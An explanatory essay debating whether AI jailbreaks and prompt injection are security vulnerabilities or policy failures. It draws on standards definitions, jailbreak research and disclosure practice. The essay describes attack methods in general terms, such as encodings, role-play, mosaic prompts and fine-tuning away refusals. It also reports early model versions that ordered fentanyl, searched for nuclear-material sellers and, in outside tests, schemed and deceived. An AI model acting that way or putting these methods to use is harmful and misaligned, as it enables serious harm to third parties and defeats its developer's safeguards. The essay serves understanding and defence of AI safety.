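# Is Unwanted Model Compliance a Security Flaw or a Policy Failure?

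## What unwanted compliance is, and what the two labels mean

Developers train AI chatbots and assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for building a chemical weapon. *Unwanted compliance* means that a model does what someone asked although its developer intended it to refuse. The best-known cause is the *jailbreak*, in which a user prompts a model in a way that gets it past its safeguards (any measures meant to stop harmful use).

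Some people who work on unwanted compliance call it a security vulnerability, like a bug that lets a stranger read your email, which someone should report, score for severity and patch. Others call it a policy failure, meaning that the model broke a sound rule, or that the rule was missing, vague or wrong. A third group decides case by case, based on what each incident breached and whom it harmed.

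The label determines who receives a report. Anthropic asks security researchers to send cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model to a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Complaints about the rules themselves go through other channels. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes feedback forms, public critiques and efforts to gather democratic input. The label also affects whether the finder is paid, because a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) covers only flaws within its stated scope. It also bears on which law applies, since a statute about security incidents and a statute about harmful products attach different duties to the same event.

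### How a model comes to refuse

A language model can continue any text, including a recipe for a poison. The developer has to add refusal, and usually starts by writing a *behaviour specification*, an account of how the model itself should act. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users, then default guidelines. Text the model only reads, such as a web page it has opened, has no authority. So the model should refuse a user who asks for help making a bomb, because a root rule forbids it, but should agree to write pirate talk with realistic swearing, because users can override default guidelines.

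OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Refusal training comes next. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the model to make answers like the approved ones more likely. This produces a tendency to refuse. Unlike a file server, which checks a permission before it opens a file, the model has no line of code that looks up a rule about weapons and stops the answer.

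Because a tendency can fail, developers put *classifiers* around the model. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. To build its version, Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic writes out categories of permitted and restricted content, uses them to generate artificial training examples, and trains the classifiers on those. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a model that will discuss mustard but not mustard gas. The output classifier scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and can cut it off partway through, according to a passage from Anthropic's research paper quoted in Willison's *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*.

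Anthropic also lists access controls, which limit who can use a capability, and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists similar measures: model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

Unwanted compliance can arise at every one of these points. The specification may not cover the request. Training may lag behind the specification, and some lag is intended, because OpenAI aims to write the specification up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can also teach behaviour that contradicts the specification, and it can never cover every situation that arises in real use. OpenAI also lists the possibility that a model gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behaves differently when the setting changes.

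Classifiers have a different weakness, which is that someone has to choose the threshold for blocking a request. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that it would mostly be happy to allow but blocks because they look too much like dangerous ones. A wider margin catches more misuse but also blocks more requests from honest users. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Offline monitoring finds misuse only after the user has the answer, though it can still lead to the account being closed.

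### What makes a weakness a vulnerability

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a standard reference among internet engineers also known as RFC 4949, defines a "vulnerability" as a flaw or weakness in a system's design, implementation, or operation and management that someone could exploit "to violate the system's security policy". Shirey counts mistakes in a system's specification among the possible flaws, so a case can still be a security matter when the model followed its rules and the rules were bad. Shirey also notes that most systems have vulnerabilities and that one that is very hard to exploit may be tolerable, so the label doesn't by itself mean that a product is bad.

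That definition depends on its last two words. A *security policy* sets out what a system must and must not allow, and to whom. Without one, nobody can say whether an odd behaviour is a breach. For example, many people have coaxed chatbots into reciting their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. Anthropic does not count this as a cybersecurity risk and does not try to prevent it, since it publishes those prompts itself. The same behaviour would be a leak at a firm that kept trade secrets in its prompt.

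A developer's rule about content, such as "do not explain how to make a nerve agent", probably does not count as a security policy under Shirey's main definition. That definition covers policies that direct how a system provides security services "to protect sensitive and critical system resources". The nerve agent rule protects the lives of people who may never have used the system, and their lives are not system resources.

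Other definitions are looser. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *security policy* collects several definitions from the institute's publications. The narrowest covers only the protection of "information objects", while the widest covers rules for all "security-relevant" behaviour of a system. A content rule could fit the widest definition, but only if answering a weapons question is security-relevant, which is the point in dispute. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, which coordinates the reporting of software flaws, allows the policy to be "explicit or implicit", so a developer need not have written the rule down as a security rule, or at all. CERT/CC also describes a vulnerability as an undesirable, exploitable and probably unintended feature that lets an attacker do things otherwise out of reach. A jailbreak fits that description rather well,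 provided that the attacker could not have got the same help elsewhere.

Whether unwanted compliance counts as a security flaw depends on which definition of *vulnerability* one uses. NIST's entry for the term lists eighteen, and only five mention a security policy. One definition requires a possible failure of "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", which means that secrets get out, data gets corrupted or the service goes down. A chatbot that explains nerve agents to the person who asked need not cause any of these. Another definition covers any software error that "permits or causes an unintended behavior". That includes all unwanted compliance that comes from a software error, but it also includes a misaligned button. The definitions come from documents written for different purposes, so citing "the standard definition" settles little unless the speaker says which one.

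The American statutory definition of an incident, which NIST's *security incident* entry reproduces, includes violations of "security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". An acceptable use policy tells people what they may do with a system, so a user who jailbreaks a chatbot may well breach one. Supporters of the security label can point out that such a breach counts as an incident. Their opponents can reply that the drafters listed security policies and acceptable use policies separately, presumably because they considered them different things. Shirey advises against an older definition with similar wording, but only because it counted mere threats as incidents, so that advice doesn't support the opponents' argument.

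The strict reading seems better for a rule that a developer has treated only as a content rule. But a developer can adopt the same rule as part of its security policy, and then the definition applies straightforwardly.

### Five meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" causes a good deal of confusion in this debate because people use it for at least five things. One definition in NIST's *Policy* entry is broad enough to cover most of them: rules that specify "the correct or expected behavior of an entity".

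A *usage policy* is the developer's set of rules for what customers may do with a model, while a behaviour specification describes how the model itself should behave. OpenAI keeps the two separate from each other and from monitoring and enforcement. Either can be violated without the other. A swindler who has a chatbot translate harmless-looking letters breaks the usage policy, even though the model behaves as specified. If a chatbot refuses to help a student with ordinary chemistry homework, it departs from its specification, although the student has broken no rule.

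In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the function that gives the probability that an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, written π(a | s). For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the policy is the trained model itself. Training raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward and lowers the probability of the rest. An engineer who says that "the policy failed" on some prompt means that the learned behaviour was bad, but a lawyer would take it to mean that somebody wrote a bad rule.

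Then there is public policy, what governments decide to require, permit or forbid. A headline about an "AI policy failure" usually means this one.

"Policy failure" still covers two different problems. The model may have departed from a sound rule, in which case the model needs fixing, or it may have followed a bad rule or had none to follow, in which case the text does. OpenAI argues that publishing its specification helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". It does help, because without a published rule an outsider can only guess. But OpenAI also says that when training has taught a model something inconsistent with the specification, it may adjust either the behaviour or the specification so that they match. The specification is therefore evidence of what the developer intended, but the developer can revise it after the fact.

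### Four cases

Four short cases bring out where the labels pull apart.

1. A user talks a chatbot into giving weapons instructions that its developer trained it to refuse.
2. Hidden text in an email makes an assistant send its owner's files to a stranger.
3. A user asks plainly for something forbidden, and gets it.
4. A user gets something near the edge of the rules, and people disagree about whether the rules forbade it.

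Case 1 is a jailbreak. Under OpenAI's 2025 specification, it falls into the category of "harmful instructions", the risk that a model does harm by simply doing what its user or developer says. The user has obtained an answer that the developer wanted to withhold from everybody, but has taken nothing from anyone else's account.

Case 2 is a *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email or web page, against its user's interest. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model,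 whereas prompt injection refers only to attacks on applications that join trusted instructions to untrusted text.

Not everyone keeps to this distinction. Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used catalogues, the OWASP list of risks in language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS collection of attacks on AI, file jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, grants that this has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input. The two may also share a mechanism. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose research Willison summarises, found that models infer who is speaking partly from the style of a text, and can give style more weight than the markers meant to show the text's source. When the researchers reworded attack texts to remove the telltale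 style without changing the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Still, a different kind of rule fails in case 2. The 2025 specification gives the hidden text no authority, so the model followed instructions from someone who had no right to give them, and an unauthorized person received the owner's files. Shirey's definition clearly covers this, which is one reason some writers sort cases by whose boundary the incident crossed.

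Case 3 is not a jailbreak, because nobody used a trick. It could result from any of the gaps in training that OpenAI lists, or from a missing rule. "Exploited" is an awkward word for asking a system a question. But the definition of a vulnerability requires only that someone *could* exploit the weakness, and a safeguard that fails against a plain request is presumably weaker than one that fails only against an ingenious one.

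Case 4 is common in cybersecurity, where the same skill serves attack and defence. Anthropic sorts requests in that field into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The high-risk group includes penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful requests in this group differ only in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier often has neither piece of information. The safety margin complicates things further, because a prompt that gets a harmless request through it has bypassed the classifier without obtaining anything the developer objected to providing. In June 2026 the US government acted against Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak of roughly this sort. Katie Moussouris, a security expert quoted by Willison, described the reported jailbreak as "the model working as intended".

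## The case for calling it a security flaw

Few people would deny that an assistant that emails its owner's files to a stranger has a security flaw. The user who talks a chatbot into giving weapons instructions is a harder case, because that user takes nothing but an answer. The argument for calling this a security flaw too has four premises:

1. An adversary wants the forbidden answer and, when the model refuses, tries something else.
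2. The adversary finds a technique that works repeatedly and that other people can copy.
3. The technique defeats a control that the developer put in place to stop this.
4. People outside the conversation may get hurt.

Supporters of the security label argue that anything with these features is a vulnerability, whether the cause is faulty code, a badly configured server or a trained model's weights.

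A jailbreak differs from an ordinary error because it involves an adversary. A model that refuses 999 out of 1,000 bad requests seems fairly safe if its failures are random and people give up when refused, but an adversary looks for wording that works and then reuses it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), likewise excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy.

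Repeatable techniques suggest that the problem can't simply be divided among subject experts, with chemists handling chemistry and lawyers handling fraud. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the same methods often work across different models and kinds of misuse, so they can classify the methods without listing what each developer forbids. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The ones they report combined simple methods that were already public.

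The claim that a control has failed needs more defence, since refusal training produces only a tendency to refuse. Classifiers are easier to call controls, because developers add them specifically to block things. A weakness can also exist without faulty code. The US non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a widely used catalogue of types of software and hardware flaw. According to a note in *CWE-1448*, added in April 2026, the catalogue describes most weaknesses as potentially insecure "behavior". That behaviour can come from design, code, configuration or data, as it does in AI.

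Strictly speaking, a jailbreak is an attack, and the vulnerability is whatever in the model or its classifiers lets the attack succeed. People often use one word for both, and MITRE concedes in the same note that AI attacks are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security practitioner's newsletter Resilient Cyber, distinguishes them by describing jailbreaks as the AI equivalent of "vulnerability exploitation".

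### How security bodies classify it

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal. The three traditional goals are disrupting a system's availability, corrupting its integrity and getting at private information. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth, "misuse enablement", in which the attacker deliberately gets around technical restrictions the owner has placed on the system's use. They count refusal training as one of those restrictions. They describe a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user that aims to circumvent restrictions on the model's output.

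The new category covers jailbreaks, which definitions of security based on confidentiality, integrity and availability do not clearly cover. Supporters of the security label can argue that specialists examined jailbreaks and found that they belonged in a security taxonomy, though a sceptic can reply that the specialists had to extend the taxonomy to include them.

An earlier edition had a fourth category, "abuse violations". Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that co-wrote the taxonomy, describes these as repurposing a model's abilities to create harmful media or support cyberattacks. The 2025 wording emphasizes the bypassed restriction rather than the harmful content, which suits the security argument better. As of March 2026, NIST had noted corrections to Vassilev and colleagues' report but no new edition.

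OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on application security, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. It ranked prompt injection first in the 2025 edition of its risk list, as LLM01:2025, and the August 2026 edition keeps both the ranking and the classification. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI testing tools, OWASP now defines a prompt-injection vulnerability as one in which input alters a model's behaviour in ways the application developer did not intend. Jailbreaking is the type in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols.

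That definition covers jailbreaks, but it also covers harmless behaviour. A customer who gets an airline's booking assistant to write limericks has altered its behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. Because the definition doesn't require harm, it is not enough on its own to justify calling unwanted compliance a security flaw.

OWASP (2026) describes the new edition as grounded in thousands of real-world incidents. Respan explains that the project collected 7,714 incidents, classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, and gave this record a quarter of the weight in the ranking and a community vote the other three quarters. On the incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten instead of ranking first. The OWASP report, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), says the count is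 low because teams fight injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

That may be right, but the count would also be low if the risk were small. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability disclosure programmes they run, so many reports may never reach a vulnerability database. For now, first place mostly reflects what practitioners worry about.

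MITRE is more cautious. Its *CWE-1427* describes a weakness in which an application builds its prompts in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. The possible consequences range from racial slurs that the model's designer did not want to an attacker running code on the machine, so MITRE does accept unwanted text as a consequence of a security weakness. But it warns people filing reports that when the main concern is jailbreaking, the root cause might be a different weakness that needs a different entry. When someone coaxes a model into explaining a poison, the model may still have distinguished the user's input from the developer's directives.

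The April 2026 revision of the catalogue lists 17 weaknesses relevant to AI products, and none has jailbreaking in its name. The nearest is probably CWE-1426, in which a product fails to check that a model's output conforms to "the intended security, content, or privacy policy". MITRE names content policy separately from security policy, but it treats a failure to enforce either one as a weakness in the software. This gives some support to the view that failing to enforce a content rule can make a system insecure.

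None of these classifications obliges a developer to do anything. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and OWASP is not a regulator.

### From reported misuse to urgency

Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They argue from misuse that is already happening, citing reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. They add that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

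Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that models become more capable with each release, so a successful jailbreak lets its user do more. Even advanced models have universal jailbreaks, including one that drew cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but until they hear about one that an outsider has found, someone with worse intentions may be using the same technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that AI developers should urgently adopt the reporting norms that cybersecurity developed decades ago, and eventually an independent clearinghouse for reports.

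The reports Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite are good evidence that adversaries use jailbreaks, and that some of these adversaries are organised and murderous, but weaker evidence of harm. They don't say what the models added to what the group could already do, and learning to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't by itself mean building a better bomb. The urgency also depends on fixes being quick. Google disputes this, saying that such issues need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

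Misuse by terrorists supports the security label because these users won't stop when a developer closes one gap. They will look for the next one, and security engineers are used to planning for people like that. The urgency of the misuse doesn't favor either label, since it would also be urgent if the cause were a badly written rule.

### Why filtering by meaning might be a security problem

The idea that content filtering belongs to computer security goes back at least to Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*. They were criticising a common practice, in which one language model judges whether another's text is acceptable. They describe any such filter as a function. Let *P* be the set of permissible texts. Then

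*f(x) = x* if *x* is in *P*, and *f(x) = x′* otherwise,

where *x′* is some permissible replacement, such as an apology. A developer can define *P* by form, for example by banning a list of slurs, or by meaning, for example by banning instructions for crimes. Checking the form of a text is easy. Their argument is mostly about meaning.

A text's meaning depends on what its reader knows. If a user and a model share a code, a harmless-looking answer can contain a forbidden one, and a filter without the code cannot detect it. Glukhov and colleagues support this argument with formal results, including one showing that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour is permissible.

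They also describe what they call mosaic prompts. A user splits a forbidden project into innocent parts, asks for each part in a separate conversation and puts the parts together afterwards. Every answer is in *P*, so the filter makes no mistakes, but the user still gets the forbidden thing. They note that Isaac Asimov found the same loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, under which several robots can together poison a human through actions that each seem innocent.

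A more accurate classifier won't catch this, because nothing is wrong with any of the texts it sees. Knowing who is asking, and what else they have asked for, might help. Glukhov and colleagues therefore want developers to stop treating this as a problem that better machine learning will solve. They point out that people working in computer security often face problems with no complete solution, and manage them with access controls and user monitoring. They also suggest classifying users and sources as trusted or untrusted, and limiting what untrusted text can reach.

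The argument's proponents acknowledge several limits. A mosaic works only for someone who knows how the pieces fit together. At the extreme, a person who assembles a forbidden text from single letters must already know the text. The proponents also did not consider safeguards that read a model's internal state.

A more basic problem is that their conclusion doesn't justify the security label as people now use it. They show, at most, that developers should manage content risk with security methods, not that each jailbreak is a vulnerability someone can patch. In the mosaic case there may be nothing to patch, since every part worked as intended.

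Later security guidance has moved in the same direction, though *LLM Censorship* may not have been the cause. Vassilev and colleagues recommend logging and monitoring what users do, banning those who appear malicious and verifying identities. They also advise building systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. The 2026 OWASP list includes the blunter advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled," as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

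### What the label is meant to bring

Supporters of the label want the security practices that come with it, starting with the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Vassilev and colleagues list four abilities an attacker may have: control over training data, the ability to send queries, control over material the model will read, and control over the model itself. The weapons jailbreak requires only the ability to send queries. Hiding instructions in an email requires control over something the model reads. Someone with a copy of the model can retrain it to stop refusing and leave out any classifier the developer ran alongside it. Unlike a behaviour specification, a threat model shows a developer which safeguards are worth building against which attackers.

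The next habit is to build defences in layers. If refusal training and a classifier each miss one attack in 100, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that classifiers built on language models may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard. If they do, the second layer adds much less protection.

OWASP favours defences outside the model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it advises limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach, on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions. This is good advice for an assistant that can send email, but it does little against the weapons jailbreak, where the harm comes from the output reaching the person who asked for it. For such cases, Vassilev and colleagues mention removing dangerous material from the training data or making the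 model "unlearn" it afterwards. They add that attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge, and that removing data can make a model worse at recognising harmful content. Part of the standard security toolkit therefore works poorly in the case under dispute.

Security engineers also assume that attackers adapt, so a good test result in March is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks in June. Vassilev and colleagues note that evaluations may miss what people with more time, resources or luck would find, and suggest continuing to test after release.

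Finally, the label is supposed to create a duty to respond. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreaks to go through the same cycle as software flaws, which are found, scored for severity, prioritized and addressed. At present a report can go without a real response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Calling the jailbreak a vulnerability would not have forced xAI to answer, but it would have put the report in front of people whose job is to answer such reports.

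### When the attacker is a customer

One objection is that security protects a product's users from attackers, whereas a jailbreaker is a user who has an account, pays for it and enters prompts through the normal interface.

Security engineers have never assumed that users are friendly, though. Banks guard against their own clerks, and broadcasters scramble channels against their own subscribers. In NIST's taxonomy, the primary user is the attacker in every direct prompting attack. Published records of software flaws also include attacks by users. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists 29 vulnerabilities under MITRE's prompting entry. In one from November 2026, logged-in users of a product called OpsTree REMS could make its chat assistant reveal its hidden system prompt. Anthropic's policy on such leaks is different, since it publishes its own system prompts, but it doesn't matter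 in either case that the user is legitimate.

This reply shows that a customer can be an adversary, but not that every customer who gets a forbidden answer is one. Misuse enablement, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, involves deliberately circumventing a restriction, and a person who gets an answer just by asking plainly hasn't done that. To call that case a security flaw, a supporter has to rely on the argument that someone malicious could ask the same question.

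### When the answer is available elsewhere

Another objection is that a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing if they could have gotten the same help from a library book or a weaker model. For example, Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic found several less capable models could reproduce the demonstrations behind the government's action against Fable 5.

Supporters of the label can reply that the availability of the same help elsewhere affects how serious the flaw is, not whether it exists. Anthropic's proposed severity framework follows this reasoning. It gives a jailbreak a low score for capability gain when existing tools offer the same help, but doesn't exclude it. Supporters can also argue that a model can give help that published information can't. A manual can't examine a failed device and suggest what went wrong, and troubleshooting is among the uses that Barton-Cooper and Gleave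 attribute to Boko Haram.

The point about assistance is sound where it applies. The broken-lock reply works under Shirey's definition, which requires only a breach of the security policy, but not under CERT/CC's, which depends on what the attacker gains. Under that definition, a jailbreak that provides no *uplift* (help beyond what the person could get from tools they already had) isn't a vulnerability. The argument's premise about harm to other people also fails for such a jailbreak, since they were in the same danger before. A developer can still call the jailbreak a security flaw, but only on the ground that a control failed.

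## The case for calling it a failure of the model's rules or values

Refusal training changes the same network that processes requests and generates answers. That makes "control" a poor word for it, because the word suggests something separate from what it protects, as a lock is separate from the room behind it. When a user gets a forbidden answer, the model has done what its training disposed it to do, and nobody has broken into anything. People who take this view conclude that the fault lies in what the model learned or in the values its developer specified.

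Proponents of this view can add that a model with better dispositions would have refused the same request, on the same servers and with the same permissions. That alone doesn't settle much, because a security engineer can say of any bug that replacing the faulty part would fix the problem. The argument is much stronger when nobody used a trick to get the model to comply, because "attack" is then a strange word for what happened.

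### Compliance without a trick

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two small open models on 330 harmful instructions. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. With safety training, the rates were 0% and 2.1%. The models without safety training had never learned to refuse, so no one had to bypass a safeguard to get harmful answers.

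A model can also miss part of that lesson. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested early versions in simulated environments, using system prompts that asked for harmful behaviour. It described the results in the model's system card (a report on its abilities and safety tests), published in May 2025. One prompt told the model it was a shopping assistant for the dark web. When the simulated user asked for weapons-grade nuclear material, the model searched for sellers. In other tests, early versions ordered fentanyl and stolen identities and gave advice on explosives. When a system prompt described a medical-advice app meant to sell sham products, they complied in almost every case.

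These prompts stated their purpose openly, although the dark-web one also told the model not to moralise. Anthropic called this willingness to comply the most concerning issue in its testing. While investigating, it found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and it made several kinds of changes to training to fix the problem. The released model very rarely behaved this way, and its rate on the sham-medicine test fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models.

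Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of the model and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic attributes these findings largely, but not entirely, to the same excessive deference to system prompts, since Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost" in most of its tests. Some of the behavior that seemed to come from the model's own sinister goals probably came from obeying too readily.

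Anthropic handled all this as a training problem. In the same document, it calls the model's weakness to jailbreaks a "vulnerability", which suggests it distinguishes the two. But it also used targeted mitigations to reduce one of those vulnerabilities, so its choice of word seems to depend more on how the request arrives than on how engineers fix the problem. Timing may also matter, since Anthropic found the system-prompt problem before release, when it had no outside reporter to answer and no customers to warn.

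### Why refusal training leaves gaps

The best-known account of these failures dates from 2023. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes. One is *competing objectives*: developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. Wei and colleagues point to the objective behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 was based. In outline, training maximised

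*reward − β × (drift from the original model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)*,

where the reward reflects what human raters preferred, and β and γ set how much the other terms count. Safety enters only through the reward, so a model can lose reward by answering badly and still gain on the other terms. A larger model trained on the same objective has the same conflict.

The other cause is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns to understand language from a huge variety of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand requests in forms it has never learned to refuse, such as a computer encoding. GPT-4 answered some harmful requests written in an encoding that GPT-3.5 could not read, so the more capable model had a weakness that the other lacked.

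To test the idea, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play method, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. But it also refused a harmless request under those prompts, and other methods still worked on it. This is good evidence for the alignment argument, because training against one technique left the underlying gap in place.

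The same experiment gives reason for caution, because the models almost never complied without a trick when developers had already trained them against the request. When Wei and colleagues asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the forbidden requests and Claude answered none. Wei and colleagues also could not inspect the training of either commercial model, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect.

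Later work mostly supports the idea of mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) found support for it by combining techniques that models could resist individually. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that refusal depends partly on grammar. Models had learned to refuse harmful requests phrased as commands, but refused less reliably when the same requests took another form. More varied training examples reduced the problem substantially. People can ask a question instead of giving an order without trying to get round a model's safeguards, so this gap can produce unwanted compliance without an exploit.

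Qi and colleagues proposed a different weakness in 2024, which they called *shallow safety alignment*. They took harmful answers and compared, at each position *k*, how a safety-trained model and its untrained counterpart predicted the next token. Their measure was

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>aligned</sub>(· | *x*, *y*<sub><*k*</sub>) ‖ π<sub>base</sub>(· | *x*, *y*<sub><*k*</sub>)),

where *x* is the request and *y*<sub><*k*</sub> is the answer so far. It equals zero when the two models predict the same thing, and grows as they diverge. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Training had mainly taught the models to open with a refusal. If an answer had somehow begun harmfully, the trained model carried on much as the untrained one would have. Conversely, when Qi and colleagues made the untrained Llama model begin with an apology and a refusal, its rate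 of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

They suggest that training takes this shortcut because nothing discourages it. The example answers people write for training don't start to explain a burglary and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with "I cannot" almost never produces the harmful middle of an answer, so it is almost never penalized for one. Safety training is also easy to undo. Six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised the safety-trained Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

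*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains this result and revises it. The explanation rests on the tendency of language models to continue in the direction they have begun. If, before safety training, a model that has begun a refusal already gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, training can barely change its predictions there, because the gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment) is smaller than *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a constant. As ε approaches zero, there is nothing left to learn after the first few words. The measured probabilities were around 0.5, not near 1, so the theorem describes real models only loosely. Lyu and colleagues also found that a model can turn to harmful text even after a long stretch of refusal, so making refusals deeper would not be enough.

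Safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of training on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, the staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. Other researchers have found that refusal depends on few of a model's components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites results that trace refusal to 50 attention heads (units that relate one part of a text to another) in Llama models, and one in which changing a single neuron bypassed it. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that such results come from selected models and do not show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter".

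These mechanisms show that the cause often lies in training, but "vulnerability" can still be the right word. Shirey's definition covers flaws in design, and a training method is part of a design. Wei and colleagues used the term, and reported their findings to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing. The mechanisms are a reason not to treat each successful prompt as a separate defect, since many prompts may exploit the same gap in what the model learned.

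### Checking behaviour against a written standard

Saying that a model has the wrong values requires an account of the right ones. A published behaviour specification provides one, at least of what the developer intends. If training teaches a model something contrary to OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a "serious bug". *Claude's Constitution* is the "final authority" on how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave, and Anthropic promises to be open, in system cards and elsewhere, about where the models fall short of it.

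Outsiders can then compare the behaviour with the text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the specification. The prompts describe everyday situations and are not designed to trick the model. Another model grades each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

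Most of these failures are not dangerous. In one test, a developer has set up a bot to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. A bot that writes three has wrongly complied, but few people would file a security report about it. The example supports the alignment argument because it suggests that writing too many poems and helping with a weapon can be the same general kind of failure, with very different stakes. The overall scores are much weaker evidence about the weapon case, because they weight every prompt equally and include no adversarial ones.

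Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that a rule never to generate certain content is easier to assess than an instruction to balance two principles. OpenAI's hard rules and Anthropic's hard constraints are the easier kind to assess. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, gives the ban on bioweapons assistance as an example of a hard constraint. If Claude explains how to make a bioweapon, it has plainly violated its specification, whatever the user did to persuade it.

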